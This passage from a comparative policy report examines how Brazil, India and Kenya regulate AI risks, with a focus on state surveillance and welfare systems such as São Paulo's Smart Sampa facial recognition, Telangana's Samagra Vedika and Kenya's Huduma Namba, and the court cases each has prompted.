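| (d) Recapturing escaped defendants and enforcing arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions | Has already issued the order, but does not approve the use of cameras | None |

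Exception (d), which covers warrants, is by far the widest. In practice it permits police to scan everyone continuously, because the software must check every passing face against the list of warrants. The EU lets police search for a suspect live only if the crime is on a fixed list of serious crimes. But in Brazil a warrant can be for unpaid child support, for which courts can jail people.

Under all four exceptions, the use must be proportionate, strictly necessary, and subject to due process and judicial control, and a public official must review the software's result. A judge could use these conditions to restrict a system like São Paulo's, but only if someone brought a case.

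Brazilian police would find it hard to justify a live search for people whose only offence was attending a banned march, because exception (a) excludes minor offences and exception (c) requires a potential sentence of more than two years. The police could still point cameras at a demonstration to look for people with warrants. The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage.

### Smart Sampa

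São Paulo's city government launched its facial recognition programme, Smart Sampa, in July 2024. By September 2025 it had 40,000 cameras (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*). Half of them belonged to companies, shops, apartment blocks and private homes. The total has since reached 50,000, and the city says the programme has led to the capture of 3,629 fugitives and helped in 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*). The programme costs about two million dollars a month (AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents*, 2026).

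The software compares faces with images of wanted and missing people. If the similarity is above 92%, the system retrieves the person's warrant from a national database that Brazil's courts maintain. Staff check the alert by eye, and municipal guards then stop the person. If the warrant appears to be active, they take the person to a police station.

The transparency report accounts for all 1,334 people guards stopped after a facial recognition alert between 22 May and 22 November 2025. The last column below adds an estimate of what perfect face matching would have changed.

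| Outcome | People | With perfect face matching |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested on an active warrant | 1,198 | No change |
| Taken to a station and released because the warrant had lapsed | 88 | No change |
| Taken to a station and released because the face did not match | 36 | No stop |
| Taken to a station and released because of errors in the records | 5 | Little change |
| Released on the spot after showing identity documents | 7 | Probably no stop |

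About 96% of the stops would have gone ahead even with perfect software. Most of the wrongful detentions happened because courts had not recorded in the warrant database that a person had been acquitted, pardoned or released. This is close to what Leveson calls a component interaction accident, since the camera, the matching software and the guards all did what the procedure required. The city argues that such cases are the judiciary's responsibility.

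*Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* (Miguel, 2026) describes a mistaken arrest first reported by the news site Núcleo Jornalismo. Police arrested a man at a public health clinic on a warrant from 2018, although he was already serving his sentence under an open regime. A judge noticed the mistake at a hearing the next day. By then the city had celebrated the arrest on its YouTube channel, where the man's colleagues saw it. He was applying for a job as a driver at the time.

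Over the programme's first full year of reporting, from November 2024 to November 2025, police took in and then released 211 people, according to AFP, including at least 59 because of mistaken identity and 141 because of outdated warrants. Subtracting the second report's figures from these totals suggests that mistaken identities rose from about 23 in the first six months to 36 in the next six, even though the city had raised the similarity threshold from 90% to 92%. The city says this happened because its list of faces grew from about 80,000 to 172,000 and the camera network expanded, so the system made more comparisons and found more lookalikes.

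According to the same report, nobody was arrested because of a facial recognition error. This is true only because the city does not count the 36 people whom guards took to a station and police then released. In 2025, police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours because the software mistook him for a wanted rapist. Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake".

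Nobody can tell from the official data whether the mistakes disproportionately affect Black people. The city has no recorded race for 49% of the people arrested in the second period or for 75% of those the software misidentified. It takes this information from the warrants, so it again refers critics to the courts. It could record the race of the people its own guards stop, which would at least show whom the errors affect.

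Some of the strongest objections concern arrests in which the system made no mistake. The city classes 595 of the 1,198 arrests as "other". A report by a group of Brazilian lawyers and researchers, cited by AFP, found that nearly all such arrests were for unpaid child support. The city's note also lists weapons, traffic and tax offences in this category, so the exact share is uncertain. A judge ordered the child support arrests, but residents who accepted the cameras to catch violent criminals may not have agreed to their use for collecting debts.

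Morando also showed AFP how the system works by uploading a photograph of himself. Within seconds it returned images of him in various parts of the city. According to the transparency report, the programme stores no personal information except images linked to wanted, fugitive or missing people. Morando was presumably not in any of these groups, so the demonstration suggests that an official with access can trace anyone, and that a mayor could already use the system to find out where a journalist had been.

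Outsiders could also have misused the data. Bolina (2026), in *Vazamentos do Smart Sampa expõem riscos da vigilância em SP*, reports two leaks from the programme. The mayor blamed human error, removed an official from duty and ordered staff to use facial recognition to log in, according to Crítica's *Nunes diz que vazamento no Smart Sampa foi por falha humana* (2026). In November police opened an inquiry into restricted data that had been exposed online for about 11 months (Jornal de Brasília, *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa*, 2026). A stricter login may keep outsiders out, but it does not limit what authorised users look up. The log of users and purposes in Article 23 would help monitor those searches if someone independent read it.

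### Does it reduce crime?

The city of São Paulo points to a fall of nearly 15% in robberies in 2025. *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation by Pablo Nunes to the Chamber of Deputies, cites a study that found the cameras made no significant difference to the city's crime figures. Nunes coordinates CESeC, a research centre on security and citizenship that runs O Panóptico, a project monitoring facial recognition in Brazil. The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a place that adopted a policy with the change in similar places that did not. If robberies fell by about as much in similar places without the cameras, the fall in São Paulo would be weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime.

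That is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, though a study this early in the programme could miss a modest effect. The cameras clearly help police find people. The 1,198 arrests included 113 for robbery, 98 for drug trafficking and 38 for homicide. The system also located 63 missing people, of whom 23 returned to their families. Police closed the files on the other 40, which the city says is the procedure when people are well and do not want to go home. Being found may still frighten someone who left a violent household.

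### Bahia and the national figures

The state of Bahia has used facial recognition since 2019 and has spent R$600 million on it, according to *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025) by the anti-corruption organisation Transparência Brasil. The organisation cites an O Panóptico report that found a low hit rate and arrests of innocent people. Nunes adds that in some of the Bahian towns that received the technology, fewer than 5% of households had sanitation services. These figures come from the system's critics and, unlike São Paulo's, do not break down stops and releases, so they are better evidence of the state's priorities than of how often its cameras are wrong.

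O Panóptico's researchers identified 509 arrests through facial recognition across Brazil between 2019 and 2022, and Nunes warned that the true number was much higher (Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*). More than 90% of the 184 arrests they found in 2019 were of Black people. When he presented to the Chamber, Nunes counted 442 projects that could be monitoring 87 million people.

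Estimates of the error rate differ widely. A report by CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office found that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil involved a misidentification, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). São Paulo's figures imply a rate of about 3%. Both could be right, since the national estimate covers other systems and São Paulo's staff discard doubtful alerts before guards act on them. However, the city is reporting on its own programme, and no independent body has published an audit of its figures.

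### Too restrictive, or already permissive?

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill in the Chamber, considers the Senate's text "too restrictive". According to Transparência Brasil, he thinks limits on facial recognition would affect essential sectors such as public security. In a joint reply, Transparência Brasil, the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede and the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights") argue that the exceptions already cover every current use of the technology by Brazilian police, and that no part of the bill's governance structure applies to those uses.

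The groups are mostly right about the exceptions. Smart Sampa mainly finds people wanted on warrants, which exception (d) permits, and its searches for missing people fall under exception (b). Ribeiro's argument is stronger on investigations. In the six months the transparency report covers, Smart Sampa used facial recognition and number-plate readers to answer 407 official requests from the state's investigative police. If any of these involved a live search for a suspect with no outstanding warrant, exception (a) would generally require a judge's approval first, which is a real but reasonable restriction on the police.

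The groups' claim about governance goes too far, because Article 23 requires an impact assessment before any biometric identification by a public body, and Article 13 requires necessity, proportionality and human review. They have a point about the drafting, however. Article 14 lists biometric systems as high-risk only when they recognise emotions, so a police force could argue that its face-matching system is not high-risk and that the logging duty does not apply. Article 23 also says that biometric identification must follow the law's "governance measures", which counts against that argument. Congress could settle the matter by adding a line to Article 14.

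Nunes would prefer a general ban. Failing that, he asks Congress to apply all the high-risk duties to facial recognition, with independent audits and published performance figures, and to require a separate law for any exceptional use. Audits would help with mismatches and out-of-date warrants, but only the ban or a narrower exception (d) would stop routine scanning of people who are not suspects.

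### While the bill waits

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until deputies had talked to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Agreement between the two houses matters because any changes the Chamber makes go back to the Senate. Ribeiro was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Congress then put the vote off until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No vote had been reported by early December.

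The government's strategy, the Brazilian AI Plan for 2024 to 2028, is titled "AI for the Good of All" and has a budget of about R$23 billion. The main risks it identifies are dependence on foreign technology and AI that deepens inequality. These are largely structural risks, and the plan addresses them by investing in computing, training and public services. It supports regulation but does not itself give anyone rights against the police.

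For now, the main legal limits come from data-protection law and the constitution. The General Data Protection Law largely exempts public security, leaving it to a separate law that Congress has not passed. Transparência Brasil argues that the existing law's principles, such as purpose and necessity, still apply to the police, and the data-protection authority (ANPD) took the same position in a 2023 technical note. The ANPD has also set up a pilot sandbox where selected projects test AI under its supervision, with a focus on algorithmic transparency. The electoral court's AI rules also applied during the 2026 elections.

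Anyone the police wrongly detain can sue, because the constitution makes the state liable for damage its agents cause. The man arrested at the health clinic sued. State lawyers argued that the officers had only acted on Smart Sampa's alert and that the warrant database was out of date. The São Paulo court held the state liable anyway and awarded him R$5,000. According to Miguel, the judges treated the YouTube video as serious but played down the time in custody.

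## India: six categories of risk and no separate AI law

India has no general AI law, and until the middle of 2026 its government held that it did not need one. Its main statement on AI risk is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the non-binding guidelines after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. One of their seven principles, or sutras, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal. At the launch, MeitY's secretary described the aim as "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025).

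### The six risks

The committee sorted the dangers of AI into six categories, each with examples. The last column applies the definitions from the opening section.

| Category | Examples in the guidelines | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | Deepfakes, trojan attacks, poisoned data, adversarial inputs in critical infrastructure | Outsider misuse |
| Bias and discrimination | An employment decision based on inaccurate data | Component failure |
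| Transparency failures | Developing a system with someone's personal data without consent | Institutional misuse, described as a lack of disclosure |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of the AI supply chain by market concentration, geopolitical instability or regulatory change | Structural risk |
| Loss of control | AI systems that disrupt public order and safety | Component failure |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons | Outsider misuse |

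The third category comes closest to institutional misuse. A company that trains a model on people's medical records without their permission has wronged them, even if the model makes no errors. However, the committee attributes this harm to inadequate disclosure, even though a company could fully disclose its use of the records without asking permission.

An employer could use accurate caste records to avoid hiring Dalits. The committee's example of bias, however, depends on inaccurate data, which suggests that accurate data would solve the problem. The committee partly covers such deliberate discrimination in an annex, where it lists the statute against atrocities on Scheduled Castes and Tribes among the laws that may apply to discriminatory hiring tools.

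Urvashi Aneja, who directs the research firm Digital Futures Lab, criticised the guidelines for a "narrow view on AI risks". As Krishnan (2025) reports in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, she said they do not address job losses, psychological and environmental harm, or market concentration. This criticism is slightly overstated, since the committee names market concentration as a cause of systemic risk, warns that recommendation engines may harm children's mental development, and wants the AI Safety Institute to forecast effects on labour. But it gives each of these only a line or a short passage and attaches no duty to any of them.

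### Where the state appears

Most of the guidelines present the state as a promoter of AI. By August 2025 the government was offering startups and researchers more than 38,000 graphics processors at subsidised rates, and the committee wants AI built into public digital systems such as Aadhaar, the biometric identity scheme. The guidelines also present the state as a protector, whose police need training to investigate AI-enabled crime, and, in the national security category, as the target.

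The committee does recognise that private organisations may misuse AI that works correctly. It asks the government to review the law against prenatal sex selection, because clinics could use image-analysis software to determine the sex of a foetus. This harm depends on the software being accurate. The annex of harms and existing laws also covers traders who use AI to manipulate the securities market.

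The six categories have no comparable entry for misuse by a public body, such as a police force that tracks critics or a welfare office that uses software to cut its caseload. Some general language would cover it, since the fairness principle protects marginalised communities from exclusion and "deployers" could include a ministry. The committee's proposals for officials concern their competence, mainly training them to buy AI sensibly and use it responsibly.

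### Five remedies

**Existing laws.** The annex pairs seven harms, such as deepfake impersonation and misleading advertising for AI services, with statutes that already apply. The likely wrongdoer in each case is a private person or a company. The list is only illustrative, and citizens can use other laws against the state. Enforcement is a bigger problem. The committee leaves it to sectoral regulators, and although the Reserve Bank can discipline a bank, no equivalent regulator supervises welfare offices or the police. The institutional plan instead puts ministries in charge of AI in their own domains, so the Ministry of Home Affairs, which controls the Delhi police, would oversee its own force.

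**Voluntary commitments** include industry codes, certification and technical standards that Indian bodies have adopted. Amlan Mohanty, one of the guidelines' lead writers, told Krishnan that India's approach "favors self-regulation and voluntary measures" and gives developers more freedom than the EU does. The proposed incentives are access to regulatory sandboxes, government endorsement, technical help and venture capital, backed by pressure from competitors and the public. A startup might respond to these incentives, but a ration office has less reason to, because it has no investors and people who need subsidised rice cannot get it elsewhere.

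**Techno-legal measures** build a legal rule into software so that a system cannot easily break it. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), first used in finance, in which data moves only with a digital token that records a person's consent. A version for AI training would apply similar controls to training data. MeitY's secretary unveiled a handbook for it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The committee concedes that this architecture has a limited role once a model is trained. The protection is also only as good as the rule, so if the law lets a department match vehicle records against ration cards, the software will allow it too.

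The committee proposes a national database of AI incidents to which individuals, companies and public bodies could report without fear of penalties. Confidential reporting makes sense for accidents, since engineers who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. But the guidelines define an incident in two ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which covers the "development, use, or malfunction" of AI and includes human rights violations, while the glossary covers only a system that malfunctions, behaves unpredictably or produces unintended outcomes. If a police force used AI to identify peaceful demonstrators accurately, the case could belong in the database under the OECD's definition but not under the glossary's, because everything went as intended.

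Under graded liability, an organisation's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and how much care it took. The committee notes that a Reserve Bank panel recommended a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off aberrations in finance, but adds that the rule of law is paramount. This approach deals with accidents, but a department can take great care over a system whose purpose is itself harmful. The committee also recommends compulsory grievance procedures for organisations that deploy AI. These would help people whom a department wrongs if Parliament or a regulator made this requirement binding and someone outside the department heard the complaints.

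The new binding rules so far deal with deepfakes. Amendments to the IT rules in 2026 put duties on online platforms and, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), set faster takedown deadlines for AI-generated content.

In a written statement to the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement. He also acknowledged that the guidelines introduce no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). Existing statutes restrict some dangerous uses, but the guidelines are not binding, so they cannot prohibit any themselves. They also advise regulators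 to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they are necessary.

### State exemptions in the data-protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is the existing law that most directly affects how a department uses AI. Section 7 lets public bodies use personal data to provide subsidies, benefits and licences if the person has previously consented to such use, or if the data is already in a government database that the central government has notified for the purpose. The guidelines' description of the Act as prohibiting the processing of personal data without consent is therefore only partly true for the state.

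The Act gives people rights to see and correct their data, but as worded, these rights apply only to data they have consented to share. A family whose details reached a welfare office from the vehicle register may therefore have no right under the Act to have a mistake corrected. Section 8 does require data to be complete and accurate if an organisation is likely to use it in a decision about someone. That duty addresses a component failure, but the family may lack the individual right that would help to enforce it.

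Section 17 contains wider exemptions:

- When an organisation processes data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, most of its duties and all the individual's rights fall away. It must still keep the data secure.
- The central government can exempt any state agency from the whole Act in the interests of sovereignty, state security, foreign relations or public order.
- State bodies need not erase data when they no longer need it, or when the person asks.

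The EU also leaves national security out of its AI Act, but its police remain subject to a separate data-protection law, which India lacks. "Public order" is a broad ground for exemption, since almost any large demonstration affects it. Defenders of Section 17 are right that a detective cannot ask a suspect's permission to read his records, but a narrower clause could have allowed for that while keeping a necessity test and independent review.

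The government notified the Act's implementing rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with most of the duties. Fines go to the treasury, and the Act offers victims no compensation.

### Samagra Vedika

The southern state of Telangana built Samagra Vedika to check people's eligibility for welfare. The system combines records from across the state government, including vehicle and property registers. These databases share no reliable common identifier, so the software compares details such as names and addresses to estimate whether two entries belong to the same person, a technique called entity resolution. If a ration-card holder seems to match a car owner, the household appears too rich to qualify for subsidised food.

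In January 2024, Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, reported that the system had confused a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad with a car owner who had a similar name. His family lost its subsidised food while he was dying of cancer. His wife went from office to office to show that they had no car, but officials believed the software.

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards, often without notice, according to the same investigation. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations through field visits. By that July officials had reviewed about 206,000 applications and found about 15,500 of the applicants eligible, or 7.5%. This rate cannot simply be applied to all the cancelled cards, because the people who asked for a review were not a random sample and the software did not cause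 every cancellation. But the reviews show that thousands of poor households had lost food they were entitled to. Amnesty International later spent a year trying to audit the system and struggled because it had no access to the software and data.

The false matches are component failures, and the guidelines would presumably class them as bias arising from inaccurate data. Better matching would have kept the rickshaw puller's family on the list. But the state government chose the procedure and the rule about cars, and even perfect matching would not have changed them. Officials could still have stopped a household's food without warning, the burden of proof would still have fallen on a widow rather than the state, and the rule would still have applied to a family whose son had bought an old taxi on credit.

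None of the guidelines' remedies would have reliably fixed this. The department that cancelled the cards would also have supervised the software, and it could have chosen not to take part in the incident database. The families got relief because a petitioner reached the Supreme Court, which could order the state to visit homes.

### Facial recognition in Delhi

The Delhi police acquired facial recognition to find missing children. In a case about missing children, the Delhi High Court encouraged them to use it to match photographs of lost children with those of children in care homes. In 2018 the police told the court that the system's accuracy was 2%, and in 2019 the central government said that it sometimes failed to distinguish boys from girls.

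By then the police had also used it for other purposes. In December 2019 the *Indian Express* reported that the police had filmed protests in the city, extracted faces from the footage, and used the software to screen the crowd at a rally addressed by the prime minister, to keep out people who might disrupt it. After the deadly riots of February 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people from footage, using voter and driving-licence records.

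Some of the risk here is technical. In 2022 the police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, that they treated a similarity score of 80% or more as a positive match. São Paulo's threshold is 92%, although scores from different software are not directly comparable. The Indian police also said they would seek other evidence before acting on a match, but a riot suspect the software misidentified could still spend a long time in jail before trial.

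Greater accuracy would not help people whom the police turn away from a rally because they have lawfully demonstrated before. The guidelines have no category for this use. It could even count as a protective use under the national security category, which mentions counter-terrorism and border security. The police could also rely on the data-protection exemptions for investigating offences and for public order.

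Finding people who killed their neighbours in a riot is a much stronger reason to use facial recognition, and an accurate search of the footage might be proportionate. But the same department decides for which of these purposes it uses its software, and no statute specifically regulates police use of facial recognition.

### The constitutional right to privacy

The constitution is the best available check on both systems. In *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges of the Supreme Court unanimously held that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may limit it only if a law authorises the interference, the aim is legitimate, and the means are proportionate. Anyone whose fundamental rights the state infringes can go directly to a High Court or the Supreme Court.

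A judge could ask which law authorised the police to scan a crowd for former protesters, and might never consider error rates. The government cannot end that inquiry just by invoking national security. In 2021, in a case about the Pegasus phone spyware, the Supreme Court refused to give the government a "free pass" whenever it raised security, and appointed a technical committee to investigate.

The right to privacy has limits in practice. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare benefits, so large state databases can pass the proportionality test. As in Europe, a case also depends on someone finding out what happened. The activist S.Q. Masood knew because police in Hyderabad stopped him in the street in 2021, told him to remove his pandemic mask and photographed him. He challenged the use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court, which in January 2022 asked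 the state to respond. The guidelines mention constitutional provisions in passing, but their annex on relevant laws does not list the right to privacy.

### A missed goal as a risk

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed mainly at Ashoka University, argues that foreign lists of AI risks fit India poorly. Many of those lists concentrate on commercial products, while in India the state uses AI in welfare, land records and health care. They also overlook caste. For example, many Indians use initials in place of a surname to hide their caste, so a system that infers the full name may reveal it.

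Their most unusual proposal is to count a missed development goal as a risk. If an AI tool for farmers helps large landowners but not smallholders with poor internet connections, it may have failed in its purpose even if it injured nobody. The proposal applies well to Samagra Vedika, because Telangana counted cancelled cards as savings, while the proposal would count every eligible family left without rice as a failure of the programme.

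An impatient ministry could also use this argument against anyone who asks for an impact assessment, because if unrealised benefits are a risk, so is delay. Aggarwal and colleagues do not argue this, and they warn against exaggerated claims for AI. Their principle would be safer with a rule that a programme's benefits to some people cannot offset its wrongs to others.

The same framework defines an "AI safety risk" much more narrowly, as a design flaw that makes a system depart from its intended function. Its practical test is whether a new version of the AI could conceivably fix the problem, which is roughly the reverse of the error-free test. Samagra Vedika's confusion of two men with similar names is a safety risk because a new version could prevent it. The definition excludes intended harms, such as Aggarwal and colleagues' example of the calculated use of autonomous weapons in war. It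 would also exclude screening protesters at a rally. Aggarwal and colleagues do count a malicious deepfake as a safety risk, because the developer should have built better guardrails. The framework's first version covers only education and lending.

### New bodies in 2026

MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The group coordinates policy across ministries, assesses effects on jobs, and is to draw up a ten-year plan for AI deployment. It is also to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The "defer" category could be the most useful part of India's system for addressing institutional misuse, because a decision to defer facial recognition at demonstrations, for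 example, would apply however accurate the cameras were. But the group has no reported power to investigate a department or hear a complaint.

The group's membership makes such a decision less likely. The 2025 committee had proposed including the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank and other regulators, but the government left them out. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists only ministers, senior officials and government advisers, including a representative of the national security secretariat. The government announced a separate expert committee the same month to advise the group. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) says its members come from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy.

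The government has become more open to legislation. In July MeitY's secretary said that existing law had been adequate for the first problems but that "we may need to make a new law", as Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. He named safety, deepfakes and skills as topics and wanted industry to take primary responsibility for the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He did not mention the government's own use of AI.

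Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, and that human oversight should cover how people use AI systems as well as the systems themselves (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). Depending on the drafting, a law that covers use could apply to departments. The consultation paper is late, and in early December MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

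## Kenya: a strategy that names surveillance and data extraction

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030*, which the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy published in March 2025, includes surveillance among its concerns. India's guidelines, by contrast, have no category for a public body that misuses AI. The Kenyan strategy also warns of "data colonialism". Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, the scholars who did most to popularise the term, compare companies that take data from people's lives with colonial powers that took land and resources. Like India's guidelines, the strategy is not binding.

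### Where the list of concerns came from

The drafters list eight concerns:

- AI may cost jobs in farming, manufacturing and services.
- Its benefits may reach only a small part of the population.
- Large technology companies may extract and misuse Kenyans' data.
- AI may discriminate against people, or someone may use it for surveillance.
- Kenya's laws are too weak to prevent misuse.
- Kenyans may end up buying AI that others make, while skilled people leave.
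- AI in public services may treat people unequally.
- Data centres and large models may strain the environment.

Elsewhere, Kenya's strategy adds dependence on foreign data centres, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Most of the risks it lists are structural or involve institutional misuse, and bias is the main component failure.

The consultation explains much of the strategy's focus on surveillance and data extraction, because people who encounter AI as workers, customers or small competitors are likely to raise concerns about power and money before error rates. Researchers interviewed officials and development agencies, ran focus groups with industry, academics and civil society, held town halls with technology communities, and posted an online survey that drew answers from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties. Interviewees complained that big technology companies had too much influence and took opportunities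 from smaller ones. They also said that many Kenyans in the AI industry were stuck in entry-level jobs such as data annotation, which means labelling text or images so that models can learn from them. Focus groups repeatedly mentioned the foreign data centres.

The drafters' method had a similar effect. They grouped people with a stake in AI by their claims to fair economic opportunity, political equality and authenticity, then looked for inequalities of power between the groups. Researchers at CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, developed this framework, according to the centre's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*.

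The consultation also had gaps. The working group included staff of Microsoft, the telephone company Safaricom and the Ministry of Defence, but its published membership list names nobody from a trade union or a data workers' group. German and EU aid helped pay for the strategy, which is awkward for a document that warns about foreign dependence but doesn't make the warning wrong.

Kenya's strategy never identifies who might carry out the surveillance. Its introduction mentions "unauthorised surveillance" alongside automated cyberattacks and disinformation. That wording excludes surveillance that a Kenyan agency has authorised. The list of concerns omits the word "unauthorised" but still names no agency.

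### Duties, bodies and goals

The strategy's tables have columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but none for a responsible body, a deadline or a budget. A few project entries include a body or a date.

| Concern | Main projects | What Kenyans would get |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and other misuse by public bodies | Compulsory ethical impact assessments for public-sector AI; guidelines on buying and using it | A duty, with nobody named to enforce it |
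| Harm to individuals | A complaints and redress mechanism, possibly through the ombudsman | A body, with no stated powers |
| Bias and unsafe systems | Safety standards, audits, and a national AI risk and safety institute | A duty and a body |
| Data extraction and foreign dependence | Stricter rules on keeping data in Kenya; a data task force; three data centres and a chip factory within five years | A duty, a body and dated targets |
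| Job losses and dead-end data work | A review of employment law; training and career schemes | A goal |
| Unequal access | Broadband, an inclusion framework and public AI education | A goal |
| Weak regulation | A national policy and "soft" rules first, then an AI Act "as AI matures" | A goal with no date |

All of these are still plans. The compulsory assessment is the most promising for limiting surveillance, because its wording covers the public sector without exempting the police. But the drafters do not say who would review an assessment, whether the public could read it, or whether a bad result would stop the project. Brazil's bill would at least require a public body to stop using a system whose risks it could not substantially reduce.

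The indicator for these ethics projects is a fall in reported incidents of "unsafe or harmful AI behaviours", such as data breaches and privacy violations. This wording shifts the concern from institutions back to systems, much as the glossary in India's guidelines does. Reports would also fall if people became afraid to complain.

The projects to reduce foreign dependence could make domestic surveillance easier. Keeping data in Kenya gives the country more control over foreign companies but also makes the data easier for Kenyan security agencies to reach. The strategy proposes encryption and access controls, which would help against hackers, but does not mention a warrant requirement.

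### Huduma Namba

In 2019 the government registered more than 30 million people for Huduma Namba, a scheme to hold everyone's identity details, including fingerprints and facial images, in one database. The Nubian Rights Forum challenged the scheme in court because it feared that the new system would shut Nubians out of public services. Kenya's Nubians have long faced extra vetting when they apply for identity papers.

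In January 2020 the High Court ruled that collecting DNA and the GPS location of people's homes was unconstitutional. It allowed the rest of the scheme to continue only after the government adopted comprehensive regulations. In October 2021 another judge held the rollout of the identity cards invalid in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional-rights group. The government had not first carried out the impact assessment that the Data Protection Act of 2019 requires for high-risk processing.

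The first ruling rested mainly on the constitutional right to privacy, and the second on the Data Protection Act. Neither depended on errors in the database, since an error-free register could still have held everyone's DNA and would still have excluded Nubians without papers.

The strategy might have added a little, since an ethical assessment could have covered discrimination against minorities, which a data-protection assessment can easily omit. But the government had already skipped one compulsory assessment, and officials could have argued that a population register is not AI.

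### Worldcoin

In 2023, Worldcoin offered Kenyans about $50 in cryptocurrency to let a metal sphere scan their irises. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, wanted the scans to prove that each user was a unique human. TechCrunch reported that the data-protection office had told the company in May to stop, but large crowds were queuing in Nairobi in July. The government suspended the project in August.

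On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled for the Katiba Institute again. The court found that the company had not carried out an adequate impact assessment and that consent obtained with an offer of cryptocurrency was invalid. The judge prohibited further collection and ordered the company to delete the scans within seven days under the data commissioner's supervision.

This is close to what the drafters mean by data colonialism, but their projects would have done little about it. The compulsory assessment covers only the public sector. Requiring data to stay in the country would not have helped much, because storing the scans in Nairobi would not have made the consent valid. The Data Protection Act supplied both the duty and the remedy, and the scanning would have violated it even if the scanner had been perfectly accurate.

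### Content moderators against Meta

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in 2022 over working conditions in Nairobi and alleged that he had lost his job for organising a union. The next year, 184 moderators sued over mass dismissals after Meta moved the work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel. Their work had included viewing killings, abuse and suicides. A psychiatrist later diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to evidence filed in the case.

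Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators directly. The employment court rejected that argument in 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the cases could proceed. These rulings rested on the constitution's labour rights and on employment law, and did not decide whether Meta had wronged the moderators.

The strategy would have added almost no protection for Sama's workers. It records the complaint about dead-end annotation jobs, but it also lists Sama's data labelling among Kenya's strengths, as evidence of a young, AI-ready workforce. Sama's workers also labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, and *TIME* reported in 2023 that they took home less than $2 an hour. The strategy proposes career schemes for AI workers and a general review of employment law, but no minimum standards for pay or psychological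 care, and nothing to make a foreign client responsible for its contractor's staff.

The government also has a competing interest in attracting more of this work. In December 2024 President William Ruto said his government was changing the law to protect outsourcing companies from such suits. The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Cabinet approved a national outsourcing policy at the same meeting where it set up a standing committee on AI.

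### Surveillance since the 2024 protests

In June 2024 young Kenyans protested nationwide against a finance bill, and police shot people dead outside parliament. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body, counted 82 abductions or disappearances between June and December, and 29 people were still missing at the end of the year. It is much less certain how the abductors found their victims.

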